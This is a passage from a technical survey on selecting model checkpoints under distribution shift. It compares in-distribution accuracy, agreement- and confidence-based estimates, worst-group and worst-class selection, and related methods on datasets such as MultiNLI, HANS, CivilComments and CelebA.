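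### Models with the same in-distribution accuracy

If two models tie on in-distribution accuracy, a developer could choose between them by how much labelled data each one needed. A model that reached 80% on MNLI with fewer examples has had less exposure to MNLI's quirks, so it might depend on them less. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, using 14 datasets across inference, sentiment analysis and question answering. They also tested the inference models on HANS.

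They called a model more sample-efficient if it needed fewer training examples to reach a given in-distribution accuracy, and more robust if it had higher accuracy on other datasets at that same in-distribution accuracy. Exact ties are rare, so they trained models on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. They tried three changes that should make a model more sample-efficient:

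| Change | Effect on average robustness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with natural-language prompts | Better with little data; the gain disappears at about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment |
| Larger pretrained model | Better for sentiment; little or no change for inference and question answering |
| More pretraining text | Better for inference and sentiment; no significant change for question answering |

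The averages also hid large differences between datasets. Larger models were more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but less robust when Liu and colleagues trained them on SST-2, which has single sentences, and tested them on full-length IMDb film reviews. They had improved on short texts but not on long ones. Prompts made models more sample-efficient on MNLI when data were scarce, but no more robust on SNLI, another inference dataset.

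Sample efficiency is therefore not a reliable tie-breaker. It is also a property of a whole training setup, so it can't rank the checkpoints of one run. Liu and colleagues tuned each model for in-distribution accuracy, so their curves describe models selected by the usual rule and would omit a more robust checkpoint that was discarded.

### When the correlation reverses

In-distribution and robust accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that between two checkpoints, accuracy rises by $x$ points on examples that fit a shortcut and falls by $y$ points on counterexamples. If counterexamples make up a share $q$ of a test set, overall accuracy on it changes by

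$$\Delta A = (1-q)\,x - q\,y$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below $x/(x+y)$. With $x = 0.5$ and $y = 20$, the threshold is 2.4%. On a validation set with 1% counterexamples, accuracy rises by 0.3 points, so the usual rule prefers the second checkpoint. On a set that is half counterexamples, like HANS, accuracy falls by almost 10 points. But a shifted set with 2% counterexamples would still show a small gain, and the two accuracies would seem to go together.

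In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals in practice on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used for tumour detection. Miller and colleagues had already listed this dataset as an exception to the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, because models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

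Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for 1 to 10 epochs and with ten seeds. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on images from a new hospital. The number of epochs explained most of this pattern, while the seed made little difference.

The pattern disappeared when they kept only the classifiers trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical streak because the classifiers had similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. A study that compares only finished models can therefore miss a trade-off between the checkpoints of a single run. In the same data, the two accuracies can correlate positively across models and negatively across epochs.

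Teney and colleagues then used standard training methods on five more datasets and found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four. On two of those four, Waterbirds and a set of research papers from different years, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy tended to differ from the one with the best accuracy on shifted data. The researchers concluded that in-distribution validation is "ill-suited for early stopping as well as model selection". They also reexamined published results and found an inverse pattern on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts. Question-answering results from the same source, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive correlation.

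The order in which the two accuracies peak also varies. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness was often highest early in fine-tuning and then declined, whereas in Tu and colleagues' runs it was still rising after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. Always stopping earlier, or always training longer, would help in one case and hurt in the other.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on some irrelevant detail of the example, and that detail can mislead it on new data.

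#### Do benchmarks with a line test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question the evidence for the line itself in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived conditions under which a shifted test set reliably reveals whether a model depends on a spurious correlation. Under those conditions, in-distribution and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks show this correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that they are unsuitable for judging whether a method removes shortcuts. The shifted set with 2% counterexamples in the example above would be unsuitable for the same reason.

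The line is still useful to a developer. A deployed model may have to handle satellite images from later years, whether or not they test for shortcuts. In-distribution accuracy is a good guide if a developer expects that kind of change, but a poor one to how a model behaves on inputs where a shortcut fails. A line on a milder shift doesn't show otherwise.

A benchmark can also contain both kinds of input. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an optimisation method to search shifted test sets for subsets where the line does not hold, and found them in widely used benchmarks. A search like this could find some subsets by chance, but the examples in these subsets had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

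### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled text

A developer often has plenty of text from the intended use but no labels for it. Several methods estimate accuracy on such text from how often models' predictions agree or from the models' confidence scores.

#### Agreement between models

The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, so it needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when neural networks' accuracies follow a line, the agreements between pairs of them follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept:

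$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{shift}}(f_i,f_j)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{ID}}(f_i,f_j)) + b$$

The developer fine-tunes at least three models, measures every pair's agreement on held-out training data and on the unlabelled text, and fits $a$ and $b$. If the fit is good, the developer can estimate a model's accuracy on the new text by putting its in-distribution accuracy into the accuracy formula. A poor fit is a sign that accuracy may not follow a line either. *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim that the pattern is universal.

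This estimate applies the same increasing function to every model's in-distribution accuracy, so it ranks the models exactly as the usual rule does. A developer can use it to predict how far accuracy will drop, or to see that the usual rule may be unsafe, but not to identify a more robust checkpoint with a lower validation score. A more elaborate version also uses the agreement between each pair of models and can change the order somewhat.

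Fine-tuned language models also tend to agree too much, because they start from the same pretrained weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied 450 fine-tuned runs of GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. It varied the random starting values of the output layer, the order of the training data, and the subset of data used, one at a time. Agreement reliably followed the same line as accuracy only when the starting values varied. When the data order or subset varied, models agreed nearly as often on shifted data as on in-distribution data, which makes the estimates of shifted accuracy too optimistic.

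Even with different starting values, the more elaborate version had an average relative error of 11.7% for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. If the true accuracy is 70%, that is an error of about 8 percentage points. Such errors may matter less for ranking if they affect all the models alike. Checkpoints from one run are a harder case because they share starting values, training data and data order.

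SNLI is also a mild test, because high word overlap usually means entailment there too. On HANS, shared reliance on that shortcut would raise agreement and lower accuracy. The models that Min and colleagues trained labeled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailment" on average. Two models that each use that label at that rate must agree on at least 89.4% of the pairs, yet their average accuracy was only 52%.

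#### Confidence

A model's confidence in an answer is usually the probability it assigns to it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turned this into an estimate called average thresholded confidence. It chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of labelled in-distribution examples with confidence above $t$ equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on $m$ unlabelled examples is then the share above the same threshold:

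$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[s(x_j) > t\right]$$

where $s(x_j)$ is the model's confidence on example $x_j$, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 85% of the validation answers are correct and 85% have confidence above 0.8, then $t$ is 0.8. If only 70% of the answers on new text exceed 0.8, the estimate is 70%. Garg and colleagues found that their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, on datasets that included ImageNet and WILDS.

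The method depends on confidence falling when the model starts to make mistakes. A shortcut can prevent that. By McCoy and colleagues' count, predicting entailment from word overlap is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete overlap. A checkpoint that uses only the overlap would answer "entailment" to all such pairs with a confidence of 0.89, which matches its accuracy on those MNLI pairs. On HANS, where every pair has complete overlap, its confidence would still be 0.89, but it would be right only half the time. Thresholded confidence would estimate its accuracy there as 100% if $t$ is below 0.89 and 0% if $t$ is above.

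Now suppose a second checkpoint bases its predictions on who did what to whom, and gets 75% of HANS right with an average confidence of 0.75. Ranking by average confidence would put it below the first checkpoint, although it is 25 points more accurate. Adjusting confidence on held-out MNLI data wouldn't help, because the first checkpoint's confidence on overlapping pairs is already correct there. Overlap goes with entailment less often in HANS than in MNLI, and a model that uses only overlap can't detect that change from unlabelled text.

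Confidence can still be useful when models have different strengths. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, proposed CosMoS, which picks a classifier for each group of similar inputs instead of one classifier for everything. It first adjusts each classifier's confidence on held-out training data, then sorts the unlabelled inputs into clusters of about 50. For each cluster $c$, it uses the classifier with the highest average confidence:

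$$f^*_c = \arg\max_{k} \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{x \in c} \max_y \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

where $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the adjusted probability that classifier $k$ gives to label $y$. To choose a single model, the developer can take the one that CosMoS picks for the most inputs. Chen and colleagues tried this with six models trained on Waterbirds with different hyperparameters. For each group of images, the model picked most often was the most accurate one or close to it. This worked without any target labels, but only on images.

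The language results were weaker. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues used CosMoS to combine an ordinary model with one trained to give extra weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong. Averaged over test sets with different shares of counterexamples, CosMoS scored 81.6%, or 81.9% without clustering, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary model. Averaging the models' outputs gave 82.0%. The standard errors were about 0.3 points. Clustering didn't help because it failed to put inputs from the same group together. CosMoS also doesn't help if the classifiers are all alike, as checkpoints saved an epoch apart often are.

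## Selecting by accuracy on the weakest group

Unlabelled text can't expose a shortcut that keeps a model confident while it is wrong. A labelled validation set can, if the developer knows which attribute the shortcut depends on and has marked it on every example. The developer can then measure accuracy in each group and keep the checkpoint whose lowest group accuracy is highest:

$$c^\star = \arg\max_c \, \min_g A_g(c)$$

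This rule is called worst-group selection. Marking the attribute is easy for the negation shortcut in MultiNLI, because a program can search each hypothesis for the four negation words. For CivilComments, people had to read the comments and note which identities they mention.

### Why the lowest accuracy

In-distribution accuracy weights each group by its share of the training distribution, but a deployed model may meet the groups in other proportions. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the new data, accuracy there is $\sum_g q_g A_g(c)$. A weighted average is never below its smallest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. The lowest accuracy over all possible mixtures is therefore the lowest group accuracy:

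$$\min_q \sum_g q_g A_g(c) = \min_g A_g(c)$$

Sagawa and colleagues used the same argument for training loss. Minimising the worst loss across all mixtures of the groups is the same as minimising the largest group loss. For checkpoints, this means that worst-group selection picks the one whose lowest accuracy across all mixtures is highest.

Suppose one checkpoint gets 40% of negated entailments right and 86% of everything else, and another gets 70% and 84%. If negated entailments make up a share $s$ of the data, the overall accuracies are $86 - 46s$ and $84 - 14s$, which are equal at $s = 6.25\%$. At MultiNLI's share of 0.7% the first checkpoint is better, and above 6.25% the second is. A developer who knows $s$ can calculate which one to keep. Worst-group selection is meant for cases where $s$ is unknown, and it keeps the second checkpoint whatever the value of $s$.

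The guarantee holds only if the groups' proportions change while the examples within each group stay similar. It is also pessimistic, because it covers cases nobody expects, such as text that consists entirely of negated entailments. Sagawa and colleagues used groups partly to limit this pessimism, because protecting a model against every distribution close to the training data can mean preparing it for implausible ones.

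### Group DRO and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on this objective, with a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. It gives each group a weight $q_g$ and raises the weights of groups with high loss as training proceeds:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, and $\eta$ controls how fast the group weights change. Each model update counts an example in proportion to its group's weight, so training concentrates on the worst-performing group.

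At first this achieved almost nothing. The table gives accuracies, in percent, for BERT on MultiNLI:

| Training | Epochs | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO | 20 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO | 3 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

After 20 epochs, both models fit nearly every training example, so all the group losses are close to zero and Group DRO has no weak group left to give more weight to. The models do worse on the small groups only on test data, where what they learned about those groups doesn't carry over. After three epochs, the models can't yet fit every training example. Ordinary training then loses accuracy on the small groups, while Group DRO loses a little on the large ones instead.

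Early stopping is a form of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. A strong penalty on large weights had the same effect in image models, but it didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, so Group DRO relied on early stopping there.

Selecting by average accuracy, as is usual, would have meant choosing the wrong group DRO run. Average accuracy was slightly higher after 20 epochs than after 3, but worst-group accuracy was 11 points lower.

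Training length made little difference to ordinary training, which scored 66.0% and 65.7%. Tu and colleagues' gains on HANS from longer training therefore don't extend to the negation groups. Counterexamples to the negation shortcut are more common in MultiNLI than complete-overlap non-entailments, so three epochs may be enough for ordinary training to learn what it can from them.

#### Why reweighted training peaks and then declines

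A simpler method than Group DRO is to sample the training data so that every group appears equally often. Suppose an epoch on MultiNLI draws 206,175 examples, one sixth of them from each group. On average, each negated entailment then appears about 23 times per epoch, and each entailment without a negation word about once every two epochs. After two epochs, about a third of the entailments without negation have never been drawn, so training up to that point is close to training on a small balanced dataset. Further training covers the rest of the large groups, but it also gives the model many chances to memorise the small ones.

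Theory also gives a reason to expect the benefit to fade. When a linear classifier can perfectly separate its training examples, training with a logistic loss gradually moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine where that is. Counting an example ten times doesn't bring it any nearer, so weighted and unweighted training converge to the same boundary. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves a similar result for very wide neural networks, including when the weights change during training, as they do in Group DRO. *Contextures* (2025) extends the result to other common optimisers, as long as training loss goes to zero. A BERT model fine-tuned for a few epochs is well short of that limit. But if the weights affect the model during training and not in the limit, the best checkpoint should come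 somewhere in the middle.

In several experiments, accuracy fell or became unstable as training continued. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under reweighting and Group DRO peaked early and then fell. It was steadier when they balanced the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones, although this can remove examples that determine the decision boundary. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports a "catastrophic collapse" in long runs that balanced the two classes of CivilComments by repetition or weighting, and suggests overfitting to the rare examples as a possible cause. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) reports that Group DRO's validation accuracy on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 epochs, although training accuracy stayed close to 100%.

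*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell over the course of ordinary training.

Measuring when accuracy on the weakest group peaks is more reliable than training for a fixed number of epochs. Sagawa and colleagues stopped Group DRO on MultiNLI after three epochs, but in Idrissi and colleagues' best setting, which used a higher learning rate, the best epoch was 5.4 on average.

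### What selecting by the average costs

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the selection rule matters. They compared seven training methods on MultiNLI, CivilComments, Waterbirds and CelebA, trying 50 hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is whether the person is blond and the shortcut is gender.

Two of the seven methods are ordinary training and Group DRO, and four others simply balance the data. Reweighting draws examples from rare classes or groups more often, and subsampling discards examples from common ones until all are the same size. The seventh method, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), gives extra weight to training examples that a first model got wrong.

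The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. For the MultiNLI column and the first of the two mean columns, both the hyperparameters and the epoch were selected by worst-group validation accuracy. For the last column, they were selected by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI | Mean of four datasets, worst-group selection | Mean of four datasets, average selection |
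|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 67.6 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 68.0 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 64.9 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 69.6 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 68.9 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Selecting checkpoints by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. The worst method under worst-group selection (69.6%) beat the best method under average selection (68.4%). Ordinary training with group labels used only for selection scored 73.5%, about 8 points more than Group DRO with group labels used only for training. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that attribute labels matter most for selection and much less for training.

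Some of the 10 to 24 points must come from choosing better settings rather than a better checkpoint.

The conclusion is also weaker for MultiNLI than for the four datasets together. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way for a fixed three epochs, with no search, and got 66.0% on the weakest MultiNLI group. Idrissi and colleagues searched 50 settings and seven epochs, selected by accuracy on the weakest group, and got 67.6%. None of their candidates seems to have been much more robust than the rest, so selection could help only a little. Using group labels in training, through Group DRO, added 10 points.

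The balancing methods didn't come close to that. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that they are too crude for MultiNLI, where few pairs contain a negation word and a model has to learn other features anyway. Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Group DRO can put extra weight on a weak group without discarding so much data.

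### A method that needs group labels only for selection

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in either of its two training steps, but it still depends on them. It first trains an ordinary model for a small number of epochs, $T$, and collects the training examples the model gets wrong. If this early model relies on the shortcut, many of its errors should be counterexamples. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of the misclassified examples repeated $\lambda$ times.

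Liu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which used group labels for the whole training set, reached 77.7% and 69.9%. However, Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that also had group labels.

Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are worse than ordinary training with worst-group selection, which got 72.6% and 47.2%. Average accuracy favoured weaker regularization and more epochs. It is also a poor criterion for this method because helping the weakest group can lower the average. On MultiNLI, the version that helped the weakest group averaged 78.6%, compared with 82.4% for ordinary training. Selecting by average accuracy can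 therefore favour $\lambda = 1$, which turns the method back into ordinary training.

The method's gain on MultiNLI is uncertain, since Idrissi and colleagues got 67.5% with it and 67.6% without it. The first model's errors are a poor guide to the negation counterexamples, because neutral pairs with a negation word, the weakest group, were only 2.2% of the errors, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

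### Sampling error in small groups

Worst-group selection often depends on very few examples, such as the 74 or so negated entailments in a MultiNLI validation set of 10,000 pairs. If a checkpoint gets 70% of these pairs right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 5.3 points.

Suppose a second checkpoint has a true accuracy of 75% on this group. If the errors in the two measurements were independent, the worse checkpoint would score higher about one time in four. Scoring both on the same 74 pairs lowers this risk, but it remains substantial for checkpoints only a few points apart. Sagawa and colleagues' larger validation set has 613 negated entailments, which reduces the standard error to 1.9 points. The risk, again assuming independent errors, falls to between 2% and 3%.

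#### Why the minimum comes out too low

The measured accuracy of a single group is right on average, but the lowest of several measured accuracies is too low on average. Whichever group happens to get a difficult sample is more likely to become the minimum, and a lucky sample in another group can't compensate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat{A}_g(c)\right] \le \min_g A_g(c)$$

where $\hat{A}_g(c)$ is the accuracy measured on the validation examples of group $g$. The same 10,000 pairs would include about 97 neutral pairs with a negation word. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 70% on both small groups and well above that elsewhere, its measured minimum will average about 67.2%.

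This bias would be harmless if it lowered every checkpoint's score equally, but it is largest for checkpoints with several equally weak groups. A checkpoint with 68% accuracy on one small group and 90% on the other has an expected minimum of almost exactly 68%, so it would tend to score higher than the first checkpoint, even though the first checkpoint's weakest groups are 2 points better.

Choosing the highest score among many checkpoints biases that score upward, as it does with ordinary accuracy. There is no reason to expect this to cancel the downward bias, so the separate test set needs group labels too.

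Watching only the rarest group doesn't avoid the problem, because the rarest group isn't always the weakest. In Liu and colleagues' ordinary model, accuracy was lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word, at 67.9%, while negated entailments, which are rarer, were at 80.4%. Contradictions without a negation word, one of the largest groups, had the second-lowest accuracy, at 77.0%.

A better remedy is to collect more examples of the rare groups. A group's accuracy doesn't depend on how common the group is, so the validation set needn't have the same proportions as the training data. To get a standard error of 2 points at 70% accuracy, a developer needs 525 examples of a group. They would have to draw about 71,000 MultiNLI pairs at random to get that many, but far fewer if they searched for hypotheses that contain a negation word and labelled only those.

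Sagawa and colleagues did something similar for Waterbirds, where they could paste birds onto any background. Only 5% of the training birds are on the wrong background, but half of the validation birds are. They warned that selection would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data, as it is for most developers.

### How few group labels are enough

Selection has nevertheless worked in some experiments with very few labels. Liu and colleagues repeated their selection with smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% with the full set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth (119 images) and 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was still 82.2% with a twentieth (993 images).

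A twentieth of the CelebA validation set would contain about nine blond men, the weakest group. With nine examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 13 points. The selection probably worked because the candidates differed by more than that. Tuning by average accuracy had produced a model with 40.6% accuracy on this group. Nine examples are enough to detect a model that fails on most blond men, but too few to distinguish 78% accuracy from 82%.

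LaBonte and colleagues adjust only the last layer of a trained model, using a few held-out examples on which that model and an earlier checkpoint of the same run disagree most. They need group labels only to choose settings, including which earlier checkpoint to use. The method still worked when they kept only 1% of the group labels for this choice, or 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA.

Six labelled examples are too few to identify a robust checkpoint. Waterbirds has four groups, so six images provide one or two per group, and a group with one image can only score 0% or 100%. A random 99 images from CelebA would include about one blond man. Selecting on such data is close to picking at random, and it probably worked for LaBonte and colleagues because nearly all the settings they considered were good. The number of labels a developer needs depends on how much the candidates differ.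 A handful may be enough for a method that is insensitive to its settings. Idrissi and colleagues searched a much wider range of candidates, and selecting without group labels led to much worse results.

### Groups that nobody has named

The minimum accuracy is taken only over the groups on the developer's list. Liu and colleagues point out that someone has to know about the spurious correlation beforehand and define the groups to match, which may be hard in a real application.

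The six MultiNLI groups, for example, are not based on word overlap. In about 0.3% of MultiNLI's non-entailments, the hypothesis is made up entirely of words from the premise. Getting all of these right instead of none would raise accuracy on non-entailments by about 0.3 points, so they barely affect the group averages, just as negated entailments barely affect the overall average. A checkpoint could therefore have the best worst-group accuracy of its run and still fail on most of the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut.

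Broad groups can hide failures too. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues used four groups, which combine all identities, and cited a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% for Group DRO. Liu and colleagues scored Group DRO on 16 groups that separate the identities and got 69.9%. The models come from different experiments, so the grouping doesn't explain the whole difference, but when identities are combined, good results on one can offset bad results on another.

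Adding attributes makes the list more complete but the groups smaller, because each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. On MultiNLI, adding complete word overlap to the negation attribute would give 12 groups. Four of them would share only about 18 of 10,000 validation pairs, so the lowest measured group accuracy would be mostly noise.

Training seems to tolerate an inexact list of groups better than selection does. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on CelebA without the gender label, using instead a related attribute, whether the person is wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training. The same 64 groups would work poorly for selection, because CelebA's validation data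 include only 182 blond men to divide among them. The experiment also worked without the gender label only because somebody had picked an attribute correlated with gender.

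## Selecting when counterexamples are not labelled

Worst-group selection requires someone to identify the shortcut and mark it on every validation example. Without those marks, a developer still has the task labels and can train extra models to help find the counterexamples. The simplest substitute is to group the validation examples by task label alone.

### Accuracy on the weakest class

Worst-class accuracy is a checkpoint's lowest accuracy over the labels. The rule keeps the checkpoint where it is highest:

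$$c^\star = \arg\max_c \, \min_y A_y(c)$$

where $A_y(c)$ is the accuracy of checkpoint $c$ on validation examples with label $y$. CivilComments has two such accuracies to compare, and MultiNLI has three.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with 13 other stopping criteria. They trained models with many methods on 12 datasets and measured each model throughout training. For each criterion, they compared the worst-group test accuracy at the checkpoint it would have chosen with the best in the same run. This isolates the effect of checkpoint choice, whereas the 10 to 24 points that Idrissi and colleagues lost by selecting on average accuracy also reflect the choice of hyperparameters.

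The table gives selection gaps and class imbalance in percentage points. Class imbalance is the largest class's share of the data minus the smallest class's share.

| Dataset | Class imbalance | Gap, worst-class accuracy | Gap, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 81 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 80 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 70 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
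| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 20 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 13 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean of these six | | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Mean of all twelve | | 2.4 | 10.2 |

When one label is much more common than the other, overall accuracy mostly measures performance on the common label. About 17.5% of the comments in Yang and colleagues' version of CivilComments are toxic. Suppose one checkpoint classifies 95% of the non-toxic comments and 55% of the toxic ones correctly, while another gets 88% and 75%. Their overall accuracies are 88.0% and 85.7%, so the usual rule of selecting by overall accuracy favors the first. Selecting by worst-class accuracy favors the second, which is the better choice if the weakest groups consist of toxic comments.

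Class accuracy, like overall accuracy, is a weighted average over groups. If the weakest group makes up most of its class, the class accuracy is close to the group's accuracy. The rule can also work for a small group if accuracy is also low on the rest of the class. In CelebA, only about 6% of blond people are men, but a checkpoint that rarely predicts "blond" does badly on both blond men and blond women.

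Much of what worst-class selection corrects is therefore a preference for the common label rather than reliance on a shortcut. Yang and colleagues' full results fit this explanation. On the six datasets with the most uneven classes, the gap was on average 13.7 points smaller with worst-class selection than with selection by overall accuracy. On the other six, the difference was 1.9 points.

CXRMultisite, one of the uneven datasets, is an exception. It combines X-rays from two hospitals, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Worst-class selection left a gap of 6.9 points, not much smaller than the 8.2 left by selecting on overall accuracy. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut can get 90% of the pneumonia cases right while missing every one from the second hospital, so class accuracy does not reveal the failure.

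#### Balanced classes in MultiNLI

MultiNLI's classes are almost exactly equal in size, so there is no bias toward a common label for the rule to correct. The rule does give the small negation groups somewhat more weight. Negated entailments are 2.2% of entailments but 0.7% of all pairs, so a 30-point gain in accuracy on them raises entailment accuracy by about 0.7 points and overall accuracy by 0.22. But the gain affects the score only if entailment is the weakest class.

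The benefit was smaller in Yang and colleagues' MultiNLI results, as this predicts. The gap was 1.9 points when selecting by worst-class accuracy and 3.7 when selecting by overall accuracy, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 3.9. Selecting by the average of the three class accuracies also left a gap of 3.7, as expected, because that average equals overall accuracy when the classes are the same size. Any gain from worst-class selection must therefore have come from taking the minimum.

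The remaining 1.9 points may be partly noise. Yang and colleagues compare against the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so luck raises its score. That set has roughly 1,200 neutral pairs with a negation word, so an accuracy of 66% on them has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Worst-class selection requires nothing extra and seems safer than selecting on overall accuracy. But these figures cover only the negation groups. Non-entailments with complete word overlap are too rare to noticeably affect the accuracy of any class, so a good worst-class score is weak evidence of good performance on HANS.

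Two other selection criteria did worse than overall accuracy on MultiNLI. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss left a gap of 6.2 points, and selecting the one with the smallest difference between class accuracies left a gap of 5.7 points. A checkpoint that is equally poor on every class would get a perfect score on the second criterion.

### Groups inferred from a biased model

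A developer can target the shortcut more directly by looking for likely counterexamples in the validation set. Just Train Twice does something similar in training, but Liu and colleagues used group labels to tune it. When Yang and colleagues tuned it by worst-class accuracy, it scored 65.1% on the weakest MultiNLI group and 51.0% on the weakest CivilComments group, compared with 66.4% and 63.2% for ordinary training tuned the same way. A developer who finds counterexamples for training therefore still needs to find them for selection.

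The selection version has three steps:

1. Train a biased model, one that is likely to rely on shortcuts.
2. Run it on the validation set and divide the examples according to its answers or its loss.
3. Score each candidate checkpoint on every part separately, and keep the one whose lowest score is highest.

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, in *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, stop the biased model after one epoch and tune its other settings for average accuracy. They treat its errors as the minority group. Because one biased model's errors are partly accidental, they train several and average the resulting scores:

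$$C(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i(c)$$

where $W_i(c)$ is the worst-group accuracy of candidate $c$ when the errors of biased model $i$ define the groups. Examples that many of the $K$ models get wrong then have more influence on the choice. Using several models made the choice of stopping time more reliable in their experiments, which used images and tabular data.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, also use the kind of error. They sort validation examples into cells by true label and by the biased model's answer, and average a candidate's accuracy over the cells:

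$$B(c) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b} A_{y,b}(c)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $A_{y,b}(c)$ is accuracy on examples with true label $y$ that the biased model labels $b$. They found that the lowest cell accuracy works better than the average for tasks with few classes. With three labels, as in MultiNLI, there would be nine cells, three where the biased model is right and six that separate its errors by type.

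Their biased model first learns to represent images without any labels. They then freeze it and train only a linear classifier on top, which is too simple to fit every training example. With this criterion and a training method that corrects for the biased model's predictions, they reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 78.5% and 78.9% for Bardenhagen and colleagues' method. The two approaches also differ in how the final model is trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selection criterion contributed.

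#### Worst-environment accuracy

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tests the criterion more cleanly. Its method, EVaLS, starts with a model trained in the ordinary way and splits the validation data in two. It takes equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples in each class from one half and retrains the model's last layer on them. The high-loss examples should include many counterexamples.

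EVaLS uses the second half for selection. An existing algorithm uses the original model's predictions to divide these examples into two environments, so that the relation between predictions and labels differs strongly between them. Splitting each environment by label gives two parts per class. Worst-environment accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any part, and EVaLS uses it to choose settings such as how many high-loss and low-loss examples to train on.

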